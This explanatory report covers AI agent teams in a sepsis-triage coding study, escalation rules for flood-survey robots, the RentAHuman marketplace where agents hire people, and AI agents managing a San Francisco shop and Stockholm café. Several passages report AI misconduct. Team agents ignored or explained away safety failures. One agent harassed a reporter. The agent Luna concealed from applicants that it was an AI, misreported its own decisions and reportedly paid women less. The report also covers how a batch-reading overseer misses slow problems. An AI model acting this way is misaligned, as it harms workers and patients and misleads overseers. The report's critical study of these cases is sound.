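Operators can respond only to problems they know about, and a team of agents may be worse at noticing problems than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software tasks. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose.

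In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. The researchers used five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest.

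Part of this pattern reversed on a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A deployer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Each coding agent kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they saw its failures less often, and they were less likely to fix the failures they saw. Some agents left the problem to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing removed 84% of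 the gap. This is strong evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them. On the news task, the same adjustment removed only 16% of the gap.

Many obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. A reporting rule can only lead to escalation if an agent notices the problem, and in the ordinary teams no agent noticed the harm in almost three-quarters of the sepsis runs.

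Naming a *safety lead* worked better. The manager made one of the eight coding agents responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file, no matter who wrote it. In another version, the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
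|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The lead helped on the sepsis task because it had a reason to test the whole program and the authority to fix the problems it found. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. The lead alone achieved almost nothing on the news task, so using both the lead and the document is safer. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised teams of Claude Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

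All of this evidence comes from software and from one family of models, and robots may behave differently. But the same problem could arise in a flood survey where one agent flies the drone, another reads the photographs and a third compiles the map. Each can do its part correctly, and an ambulance following the map could still drive into deep water. HMCF makes this more likely in one respect, because each robot's agent processes only messages that contain its name. A safety lead for the survey would compare readings from different sources and have the power to suspend any task, even against the planner's instructions.

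### What an escalation rule must specify

A rule for calling a person must specify the trigger, the person called, the time allowed and a safe state if nobody answers. The conversational design with autonomous, parallel and emergency modes did not specify the time allowed. Rules for the flood survey might look like this, though the office would have to adjust the figures to its own equipment.

| Trigger | Person called | Time allowed | Safe state if nobody answers |
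|---|---|---|---|
| Water reaches a robot's axle | Robot operator on duty, then a named deputy | 4 minutes | Robot backs out to dry ground |
| Two readings for one road differ by more than 20 cm | Officer responsible for the map | 10 minutes | Map marks the road as unknown |
| Resident reports fast water | Emergency officer | None, since the resident leaves at once | All tasks at that spot stay suspended |
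| Three robots lose contact within a minute | Emergency officer and a second operator | 2 minutes | Drones fly home and ground robots back out |

Where possible, the trigger should be something a sensor or a simple program can measure, because an agent may not recognise trouble or may treat it as another agent's job. However, sensitive triggers can reduce the number of robots one operator can run. If they cut the average neglect time from 9 minutes to 4, an operator whose interventions take one minute can run 5 robots instead of 10. The office therefore has to choose the triggers and the team size together.

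A robot's call for help should go to one named person, with a deputy. Li and colleagues describe VADER, a system in which a robot posts its request on a shared platform where any person or robot can respond. This may bring help quickly on a quiet day, but during a flood each operator might assume another will take the request. The person who answers also needs enough authority to fix the problem. If an operator can move one robot but can't suspend the planner's task, the planner may send the next robot to the same place.

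How long a robot can wait for a person's answer depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose the water at a robot's axle is rising by 1 cm a minute and will reach the electronics after another 6 cm. If the robot needs 2 minutes to back out, it can wait 4 minutes for an answer. An operator who takes a minute per robot can help four robots in that time. If ten are in the same trouble, the other six have to leave without advice.

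Stopping can be unsafe. A car that halts in a traffic lane is still in danger, which is presumably why some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour until it is out of the lane. According to Reuters, Waymo had used this only in training. A drone that stops in the air has to land before its battery runs out, and a resident standing in water shouldn't wait there for a reply. The safe action for people is to leave, and no rule should require them to ask first.

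The safe state also has to work without a connection. A robot that has lost contact can't receive an order to retreat, so it must already carry that instruction and a timer that starts when the signal drops. The fixed rules on Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server are a good pattern for this.

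## How AI agents hire people through marketplaces and check their work

When rising water forces the flood survey's robots back to dry ground, some roads will still have no reading. If no volunteer lives near one of those roads, the agent could pay a stranger to photograph a street sign from a safe spot. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks like this. The agent relies on a worker it can't see, and the worker follows instructions from a hirer that may be a person or a program.

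### One hire from search to payment

Pkg Stats' *RentAHuman MCP Server*, a copy of the company's guide for connecting agents, lists the requests an agent can make at each stage. The agent first needs an account. It can register itself with a name and email address, or get a code that a human operator enters to link the agent to their account.

The agent then searches for workers by skill, rate or name, reads their reviews and messages the ones who look suitable. It can also publish a task, which the site calls a bounty. The posting gives a title, instructions, a price and the number of people wanted, up to 500. Workers apply, and the agent accepts or rejects each application.

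When the agent hires a specific person, it can also state what counts as finished. In the guide's example, the requirement is ten high-resolution photographs of each product on a white background. For the flood sign, the agent might ask for one picture showing the whole sign and the waterline, taken from the dry pavement. The worker does the job and uploads the proof.

A third party holds the money in escrow until the hirer approves the work. RentAHuman tells hirers to compare the proof with the task before releasing the money. If the hirer does nothing, the money goes to the worker automatically, which in the guide's example happens two days after the deadline. A dissatisfied hirer can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews the case. The marketplace adds an 18% fee to the hirer's bill, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, so a photograph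 that earns the worker $15 costs the hirer $17.70.

A human is most likely to see the hire at the payment step. When a standard account hires a particular person, it receives a link to a checkout page. Unless the agent has its own payment card, its operator has to pay there, and an operator who reads the task first can refuse. Enterprise accounts skip this step and pay after the work is complete, so the agent can finish the whole hire before anyone looks at it, and the worker starts before the hirer has deposited anything. Clubic reports that RentAHuman's terms make the client behind an agent responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the people it recruits, though who counts as the employer is a separate legal question.

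### Far more profiles than jobs

In early December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. Its front page gave no number of completed jobs.

Anyone can create a profile, so the number of profiles mostly measures interest. In March, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reported about 590,000 registered workers and quoted a co-founder's figure of more than 5,500 completed jobs, which is the best figure for finished work. Even if each job had gone to a different person, only about one in 100 registered workers would have had one.

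The advertised number of jobs can also be misleading. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every posting they could see on 20 February, when the marketplace's front page advertised 12,049 bounties. They found 303 postings with a total of 12,049 places for workers. A single request for 500 people to follow a social media account had apparently been counted as 500 bounties.

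### What people found when they looked for work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire to AI agents for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour, so he applied for tasks himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent ten messages within 24 hours. Some came only 30 minutes apart, and the agent then wrote to his work email, Futurism reports. For his last job, putting up flyers for 50 cents each, he took a taxi to collect the flyers and found that they weren't ready.

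The persistent agent may have been less independent than it seemed. *There was a request for sex, but that's not my field* (2026) describes the flower delivery as a marketing stunt by a human user. One woman interviewed there paid $9.99 for verification and then received three "tasks" that all involved downloading files. Her antivirus program warned her about the first.

Some people did get paid. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more, according to Semafor. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) mentions a $70 job holding up a sign. It also describes four workers whom no AI had ever hired, one of whom had earned $3 and was still owed money for other tasks. These cases are too few to give a success rate, and most come from the site's first weeks, but they are consistent with the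 gap between the number of profiles and the number of jobs.

Other workers never get to apply. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer in Iran writes that he learned while registering that bounties were not available in his country.

### Who is on the other side

Mehta and Deshkumar's study is the most detailed record of what hirers asked for. The median price was $25 per worker. The table shows the status of the 303 postings on the day of the download.

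| Status | Postings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 168 | 55.4% |
| Cancelled | 50 | 16.5% |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 | 12.9% |
| Completed | 37 | 12.2% |
| Partially filled | 9 | 3.0% |

Even the 12.2% may overstate how much work was finished. Of the 37 postings marked complete, 35 showed no workers, and a hirer can apparently mark a posting complete without hiring anyone. But many postings were only days old at the time of the download, so some of the open ones may have found workers later.

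Of the 303 postings, software sent 99 through what the study calls programmatic channels, 47 of them through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that also connects language models to drones, and 52 through the site's ordinary programming interface. The other 204 came through the website. Regardless of channel, 300 of the postings carried the label "human", so a worker could not tell who or what was hiring.

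A task posted programmatically didn't necessarily come from an autonomous agent. A person can write a task and have a script submit it, or check the wording before an assistant posts it. Automated postings can also be missed, because a program that fills in the website's form looks like a human visitor. The 99 postings are therefore a minimum for automated posting, but they are weak evidence of how many hirers were agents acting on their own.

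Mehta and Deshkumar found other signs of automation. The busiest account published 20 tasks, half of them less than about 30 seconds apart, and used three different names, one of them "Claude". Some postings told workers to send results to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer, where a program was presumably set up to receive them. This is good evidence that software posted the tasks and collected some of the answers, but it doesn't show who chose the goal. An investigator would need the agent's logs and its owner's instructions to determine that.

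By October the labels had become more varied but no more reliable. iProfesional reports a count of 779 postings: 676 labeled "human", 72 labeled "agent" or "bot", and 31 labeled something else. Nobody could verify the labels. RentAHuman's founder said most postings come from people who run or use agents.

Uncertainty about whether a person wrote the instructions affects a worker's safety. A worker who believes a person wrote them may assume that this person has thought about the current near the street sign, when nobody has.

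### Screening out harmful tasks

Some of the postings were requests for help with account fraud, impersonation or fake engagement on social media, and others were requests for information about places or people. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to flag postings with telltale words or unusual combinations, such as many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings. Mehta and Deshkumar judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless.

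That result probably overstates how well the rules work. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the postings and tested them on the same postings, so the rules may work less well on new ones. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, because its list of abuse types adds up to 35 postings but the rules supposedly caught 51. If 35 is right, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms. Anyone who knows the rules can also reword a posting to avoid being flagged.

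Legitimate surveys could trigger the same rules. A request for 500 residents to photograph street signs for a dollar each has many openings and low pay. The study also classes a $10 request for a glacier photograph with location data as reconnaissance, but a climate researcher might well make the same request.

A single task often doesn't reveal its purpose. JURIST points out that an agent can divide a harmful goal into errands that each look harmless and give them to people who never meet. A filter that checks one posting at a time would miss this. The marketplace would have to compare all the tasks from one account, which works only if the hirer can't easily open another. RentAHuman's agents can create several identities, so the marketplace should compare all tasks from the same payer.

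### What a photograph can prove

According to Becher, workers on RentAHuman usually prove they did a job by submitting a photograph that carries a time or a location, which the site calls "proof of presence". CarbonSkills, a smaller service, lets an agent set a point on the map and a radius, and the worker must take the picture inside that circle. The agent then receives the coordinates, the time, the result of an AI check of the image, and a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

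| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The scene looked like this at some time | An old or staged picture |
| Location data | The phone reported this position | A false position, or the wrong sign on the right corner |
| Time | The phone or server recorded this moment | A phone with the wrong clock |
| Hash | Nobody has changed the file since | Anything untrue in the original |
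| Second worker's report | Two people gave the same answer | A mistake that both made |

CarbonSkills describes its package as cryptographic proof of completion. The cryptography covers only the file, so a photo of the wrong street sign can still pass every automatic check if it was taken within the permitted area.

A flood office could make it harder for workers to pass off old pictures as new by asking them to include something unpredictable, such as a hand signal that the office chooses when the worker arrives. It could also ask for a second, wider picture that shows the street name, to check that the worker photographed the right sign.

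### When workers disagree

An agent can also check work by asking several people the same question. One automated account in Mehta and Deshkumar's data posted seven tasks in which workers had to phone a public library and confirm facts such as its opening hours. Software that checks work this way needs a rule for resolving conflicting answers. A majority vote is the simplest rule, but it gives careless and careful workers equal weight.

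Suppose the office wants to know whether a road is flooded. Before any reports arrive, it considers both answers equally likely. Ana, who is right 90% of the time, reports that the road is flooded. Ben and Chloe, who are each right 60% of the time, report that it is dry. The three people's errors are independent, and each is equally reliable whether the road is flooded or dry.

If the road is flooded, Ana is right and the other two are wrong. The chance of getting these three reports is then

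0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

If the road is dry, Ana is wrong and the other two are right, which has a chance of

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The first figure is four times the second, so the probability that Ana is right is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. A majority vote would have marked the road as dry. "Dry" would be the more likely answer only if at least six workers like Ben and Chloe all disagreed with Ana.

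The result depends on each of the assumptions.

| What changes | Probability that Ana is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Chloe simply copied Ben's answer | 0.86 |
| The road had only a 1 in 5 chance of flooding beforehand | 0.50 |
| Ana is really right 70% of the time | 0.51 |

When Chloe copies Ben, her report adds no information, so the office should count the two as one. Copying misleads the office more when all the reports agree. If three independent workers are each right 60% of the time and all report a dry road, they are right with probability 0.77. If two of them copied the third, the probability is only 0.6, but the office sees the same three matching reports. Wrong instructions from the agent could also mislead all three workers, as the outdated map misled both plan reviewers. A robot or a fixed gauge would therefore be a better second source than another worker.

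The last row of the table matters most in a new marketplace, where many workers have done few jobs or none. If Ana's 90% is the share of her past work that agents approved, it partly measures how readily those agents approved work. The office could get a better estimate by sometimes sending workers to a place where it already knows the answer, such as a sign beside a working gauge.

Even with a correct probability, an office has to decide what to do. If the chance of deep water, based on the reports, were only 20%, a careful office would still keep ambulances off the road until someone had looked again.

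### When the agent rejects good work

An agent that misjudges a proof can either accept a bad photograph, which puts a false depth on the map, or reject a good one, which leaves a worker unpaid. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, workers on RentAHuman get paid only when the agent is fully satisfied.

Suppose 1,000 people each send an agent a photograph, and 50 of the photographs are fake. The agent catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine photographs, so it rejects 45 fakes and about 48 genuine ones. More than half of the people it refuses to pay did the job, even though it judged about 95% of the photographs correctly. At that rate, a rejected worker has good reason to ask for a person to review the decision.

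Whether workers can get a review of rejected work depends on the marketplace. RentAHuman's guide for agents lists a tool that hirers can use to open disputes but no equivalent for workers, though a manual for hirers would not necessarily mention one. The terms of KlawWorker, another small service, let workers ask the company's staff to review work that an agent has rejected. The staff can release the payment, return it or split it, and their decision is final.

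Escrow also doesn't help a worker whom the hirer never formally accepted. In Mehta and Deshkumar's marketplace study, one of the two applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The hirer never accepted the application and paid nothing, but gained a follower. Because so many completed postings show no hired worker, Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common. That is weak evidence, since hirers could also have closed test postings or found someone elsewhere. Still, RentAHuman's design makes it possible. For some data-collection tasks, hirers can replace the usual application with an immediate upload, so people hand over their photographs before anyone has agreed to hire them.

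Mehta and Deshkumar propose barring hirers from closing a task after people have applied unless they pay or formally reject the applicants. They also want the site to show which channel a posting came through and to warn workers about risky kinds of task. The first rule would have given the unpaid author an answer, but not necessarily payment. For the flood survey, the office should accept a resident before asking for the picture.

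### People on call

Bhatt objects to the missing payments, but he also worries about the burden a "Human API" places on the people who answer an agent's questions. When an agent is unsure about the physical world, asking a person is nearly always its safest option. The person gives up time, attention and some privacy, which the agent's designers rarely take into account. An agent that minimises delay will also keep returning to whoever answers fastest, so the most helpful people get the most requests.

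The burden can also fall on people who never signed up. Bhatt mentions a user whose agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. He adds that too many questions can lead to approval fatigue, and the agent then acts confidently on careless reports.

This objection holds only partly for marketplace workers, because they apply for tasks and can name a price, but it still holds fully for the restaurant staff.

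Bhatt's first remedy is to log every request, recording whom the agent asked, what it asked and what it did with the answer. Auditors could inspect these logs like financial records. If a log covered all of the deployer's agents, it might also reveal a harmful goal that an agent had split into innocent-looking errands. The log would create a privacy risk of its own, since a flood survey's log would show where hundreds of residents had been.

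He would also limit how many questions an agent may ask per hour. RentAHuman's guide already has a small limit of this kind, one notification email per recipient every four hours. Such a rule can't stop an agent from writing to an address it found elsewhere, as happened to Rogers. A limit per agent is easy to evade if one deployer can run many agents, so limiting how often each person can be asked would protect people better. Urgent warnings would need an exemption.

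Bhatt wants workers to have a minimum rate of pay, notice that an AI agent is directing them, and a right to refuse tasks that are unsafe or invade someone's privacy. People outside the market should be able to find out whether an agent has built a profile of them, correct it, and opt out. The right to refuse seems most urgent for physical work, because a log shows a dangerous request only after someone has received it.

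### The case for hiring people

RentAHuman's founders expect AI to increase the demand for human work. On *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of their investor Y Combinator, they list jobs such as recording household chores to train robots and taking photographs in shops, along with an experiment in which an AI manages a laundromat. The lawyer in Iran thinks a market open to everyone could be an extraordinary opportunity for people with few other ways to earn foreign income, although banks and automatic sanctions checks exclude many of them.

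The demand is plausible, since agents that plan physical work need somebody to do it. But a few thousand jobs among hundreds of thousands of profiles is little evidence of a new source of income, and with so many applicants for each job, workers have hardly any power to ask for more pay. Older markets for small tasks don't guarantee an income either. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people had long done such tasks online, shut down on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs*.

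A stronger argument for involving people is that they do some things better than AI. Vesti.bg, relaying a CNBC report, describes three companies whose AI assistants pass tasks to human staff: Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo. Duckbill's chief executive says people still outperform AI at tasks that need judgement about the real world. In an example from Dazzle, a customer wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table. The AI confused the two and began to consider whether the table top would fit the window. A member of staff noticed and took over.

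These companies sell human help, so they have an interest in saying that customers need it. One anecdote also doesn't show how often staff catch such errors. Some of the work has little to do with judgement, such as when Wajo's staff solve the puzzles that websites use to keep automated visitors out. Privacy is also a problem, because customers who think they are talking only to software may reveal things they would not tell a stranger. Dazzle and Duckbill say they vet their staff.

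Still, the example counters Bhatt's picture of people as sensors in one respect. The member of staff could catch the mistake because they saw the customer's whole request, and they had the authority to take over the job. A marketplace worker who receives one instruction and an upload button has neither the context nor the authority. The flood office could easily provide the context by telling the resident why it wants the photograph. A resident who knows that an ambulance needs the road can report that the sign is bent, that the water is deeper around the corner or that the lane behind the school is dry.

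## What happened when AI agents managed shop and café staff

Unlike marketplace workers, who deal with an agent for a single errand, the staff of two small businesses owned by Andon Labs have reported to AI agents for months. Luna manages Andon Market in San Francisco, and Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Neither business has robots, so they show only how agents manage people.

### A shop whose manager has no body

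Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna also listed software for payments, the checkout and personnel records.

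Luna, the AI that runs the shop, instructs staff through Slack. It gives them tasks, asks for photographs of the shop and changes the rota, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) says staff greet customers and restock shelves. Customers pick up a corded telephone and tell Luna what they want to buy.

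Andon Market's agent, Luna, described its job in *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening. Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Its examples include ordering tinned seafood and changing staff schedules. It refers broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs.

Luna's description of its own work is weak evidence. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that Luna told NBC why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to admit that the shop sells no tea. People also do more than the post suggests. Andon Labs approves significant purchases, and its team handles personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift.

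### Hiring, rotas and days off

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants itself. It offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes, and it turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that he couldn't see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

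Luna left this out of the advertisement on the grounds that it would confuse people and probably put off good applicants. That may well be true, but those applicants would have had good reason to care about it.

The magazine Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. This claim rests on one article. With so few employees, it would also be hard to tell whether the gap reflected unequal treatment or different duties.

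Scheduling went wrong almost immediately. Luna had nobody on the rota for the shop's second day and emailed every employee to ask who could come in. It planned too few staff for a busy weekend and changed the plan after a discussion with the team. It also scheduled an Andon Labs employee for an early Sunday morning when that person wasn't due to work.

Luna and Mona together approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to TechFeed's Japanese digest of The Decoder's reporting. According to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, Luna granted days off even when this meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money. It also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. If it did, Andon Labs would have been responsible.

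Luna could be strict too. When the cameras showed an employee using a phone during a quiet spell, it added tighter rules on phones to the staff handbook. Luna may have been stricter about phone use than lateness because it could see phone use in a single camera image, but had to connect events over several weeks to notice a pattern of lateness.

### The dismissal of August 2026

Luna set the attendance policy itself, in a handbook that it wrote six days before the hire, according to TechFeed. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.

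One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one day when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. If they were spread evenly, the third came around the fourth shift, when a warning was due under the policy. The employee had also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

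Luna did not apply the policy because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to Andon Labs, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether this employee was the right fit.

Even then, Luna first proposed only a verbal caution, according to TechFeed, or a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. An Andon Labs researcher replied that the employee had already had formal conversations and received written warnings. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

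People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it. On 14 August, Andon Labs announced the dismissal as the first by an AI boss that it knew of.

It is unclear who gave the earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had been issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training for months. This is hard to reconcile with the 27 late arrivals that drew no warning, or with Luna treating the matter as new in its first proposal. Perhaps Andon Labs staff gave the warnings, or Luna gave them and lost the record. The source matters because Luna changed its recommendation only after hearing about the warnings.

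"An AI fired a worker" therefore overstates Luna's role. People chose the employee and the timing, asked a leading question and supplied the fact that changed Luna's answer. But that fact was relevant, and a human manager who learned of earlier warnings might have changed their mind too. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner.

A short program that counted late arrivals would have detected the problem in the first week or two. It should have alerted a person instead of issuing the warning itself, because a count doesn't show whether someone was late out of habit or because their bus was late.

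### Would another model have decided differently?

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven models. It did the same with the next decision, which was whether to hire a replacement whose application raised several concerns. TechFeed reports these results.

| Decision | Result of the replays |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the employee | Four models recommended it every time, GPT-5.6 Terra never |
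| Hire the replacement | Recommended in 21 of 21 runs |
| Check references first, after a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | 18 of 21 |
| Hire anyway, after a trial shift and with no referee reached | 17 of 21 |

More capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. In an extra test, the old model GPT-4o recommended it in only 20% of runs. Three runs per model is a small sample. The replays also evidently began from a case that people had already put in front of the model, so they give some evidence of each model's judgement once somebody has raised the problem, but don't show whether it would have raised the problem unprompted.

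The hiring results are more worrying for an employer. Luna itself could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended the hire. It dropped the hire only because Andon Labs required at least one reference. The models asked for references but mostly did not treat missing ones as a reason to reject the applicant.

### Who could overrule whom

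The five powers in the shop fell roughly as follows.

| Power | Luna | Andon Labs | Shop staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | Shifts and daily tasks | The review of the employee | No |
| Approve | Most orders and all leave | Large purchases and the dismissal | No |
| Watch | Staff, by camera and message | Luna | Luna's mistakes, as they ran into them |
| Stop | Single shifts | A job, or Luna itself | Own work, by leaving |
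| Answer | No | As legal employer | For own conduct |

Andon Labs says it intervenes only over illegal or unethical decisions, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The dismissal does not fit that rule, because overlooking lateness was neither illegal nor unethical and the company stepped in anyway. Its broader involvement probably helped the shop, but it makes it difficult to tell how much Luna ran the business.

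How the company monitors its agents may explain why the lateness went on for weeks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), written before the shop existed, describes an automatic overseer that reads an agent's messages in overlapping batches. The report says the overseer lacks context and often can't check whether an agent is telling the truth. To catch problems that develop more slowly, the company periodically gave long stretches of the history to a reasoning model. If the company still monitored Luna this way, a batch with one friendly "no worries" to a late employee would have looked harmless, even if it was the tenth such message that month.

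The staff could see such problems but had no formal means to correct them. Two members of a hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs in June, when Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take any payment because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken. With a key to the till and permission to use it, the employee could have completed the sale during their visit.

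### Mona's eggs

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The barista Kajetan Grzelczak at first thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April. Mona hired him after a 30-minute interview.

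Mona was much worse at ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to Mona's limited context, which no longer included its old orders. Luna's missing handbook seems to have the same cause, and both problems resemble the lost instructions in the email experiments.

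The staff caught some of Mona's mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode, according to the company's own post, quoted in *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

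The oven exchange is the most useful of these stories for anyone who plans physical work. Mona's first mistake wasted some eggs, but its second was an instruction to put eggs in a fast oven, which could have hurt somebody. The only check on that instruction was a barista who knew it was dangerous.

Grzelczak nevertheless likes working for Mona. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, he calls it a surprisingly good boss that communicates well, lets him speak his mind and lets him add his own items to the menu. He prefers the job to his previous café jobs. He also told AFP that the pay is good, but that Mona sends messages late at night and doesn't always handle leave properly, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

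Workers' opinions in San Francisco vary more. One part-time employee told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had, working under "a damn near non-entity", and worried mainly that Luna wasn't making the shop any money. Ynetnews, citing TIME, quotes other workers who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Pirate Wires reports that Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so one more interview could change the overall impression.

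A better model might make fewer of these mistakes. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Labs' co-founder said the company plans to switch to stronger models as they come out. Project Vend, an earlier shop that Andon Labs and Anthropic set up in Anthropic's lunchroom, offers some evidence that this could help. The shop lost money in its first phase. The agent then got a newer model and better tools for tracking stock, customers and payments. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but the agent was still naive about contracts and impostors. Because the model and the tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the model alone. A stock list that Mona had to check before each order might have prevented the purchase of the second and third thousand gloves at very little cost.

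### What the accounts leave out

The reported losses vary with the date and with what each outlet counted.

| When | Business | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| April | Shop | About $13,000 lost |
| Mid-May | Café | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 of the budget spent |
| After four months | Shop | "Down" $62,000 |
| November | Café | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

The Hustle's $62,000 figure is doubtful. According to other reports, the shop still had about $61,000, which would put its spending nearer $39,000. Either way, business was poor. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September SFGATE report of a shop with no customers.

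Luna calculated in April that the shop would break even at about $500 a day. Rent alone is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. That leaves about $250 a day for stock, the attendants' wages and everything else, so the estimate looks far too low. A colleague who checked the figures and had some say in the decision could have caught this kind of error.

The café served 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in on many days. Some early customers presumably came to see the AI, so bad management may not explain the whole decline.

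None of these figures shows what it cost to correct the agents. Baristas checked deliveries, explained kitchen equipment to Mona and rewrote the menu when the bread failed to arrive. Suppose two of them each spent 20 minutes a day on this. Over a five-day week, the café would pay for 3 hours and 20 minutes of supervision recorded as ordinary barista work. When a barista reads a work message at midnight, that time is unpaid unless the contract covers it.

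At the shop, people from Andon Labs did much of the correcting. They arranged pay for cancelled shifts, prompted the review, delivered the dismissal and set the rule on references. An ordinary employer that bought an agent to replace a manager would have to pay somebody to do this work. It might also give the staff who catch errors a title, some extra pay and the power to cancel an order, which would be more useful than displaying the tinned tomatoes in a Hall of Shame.

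### Experiments with more workers

Andon Labs also benefits from the attention its businesses attract. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the company. The staff also have guaranteed pay. Fortune reports that the company wrote at the launch, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added, "For now." Luna's mistakes might have seemed more serious to staff whose rent depended on the shifts it scheduled.

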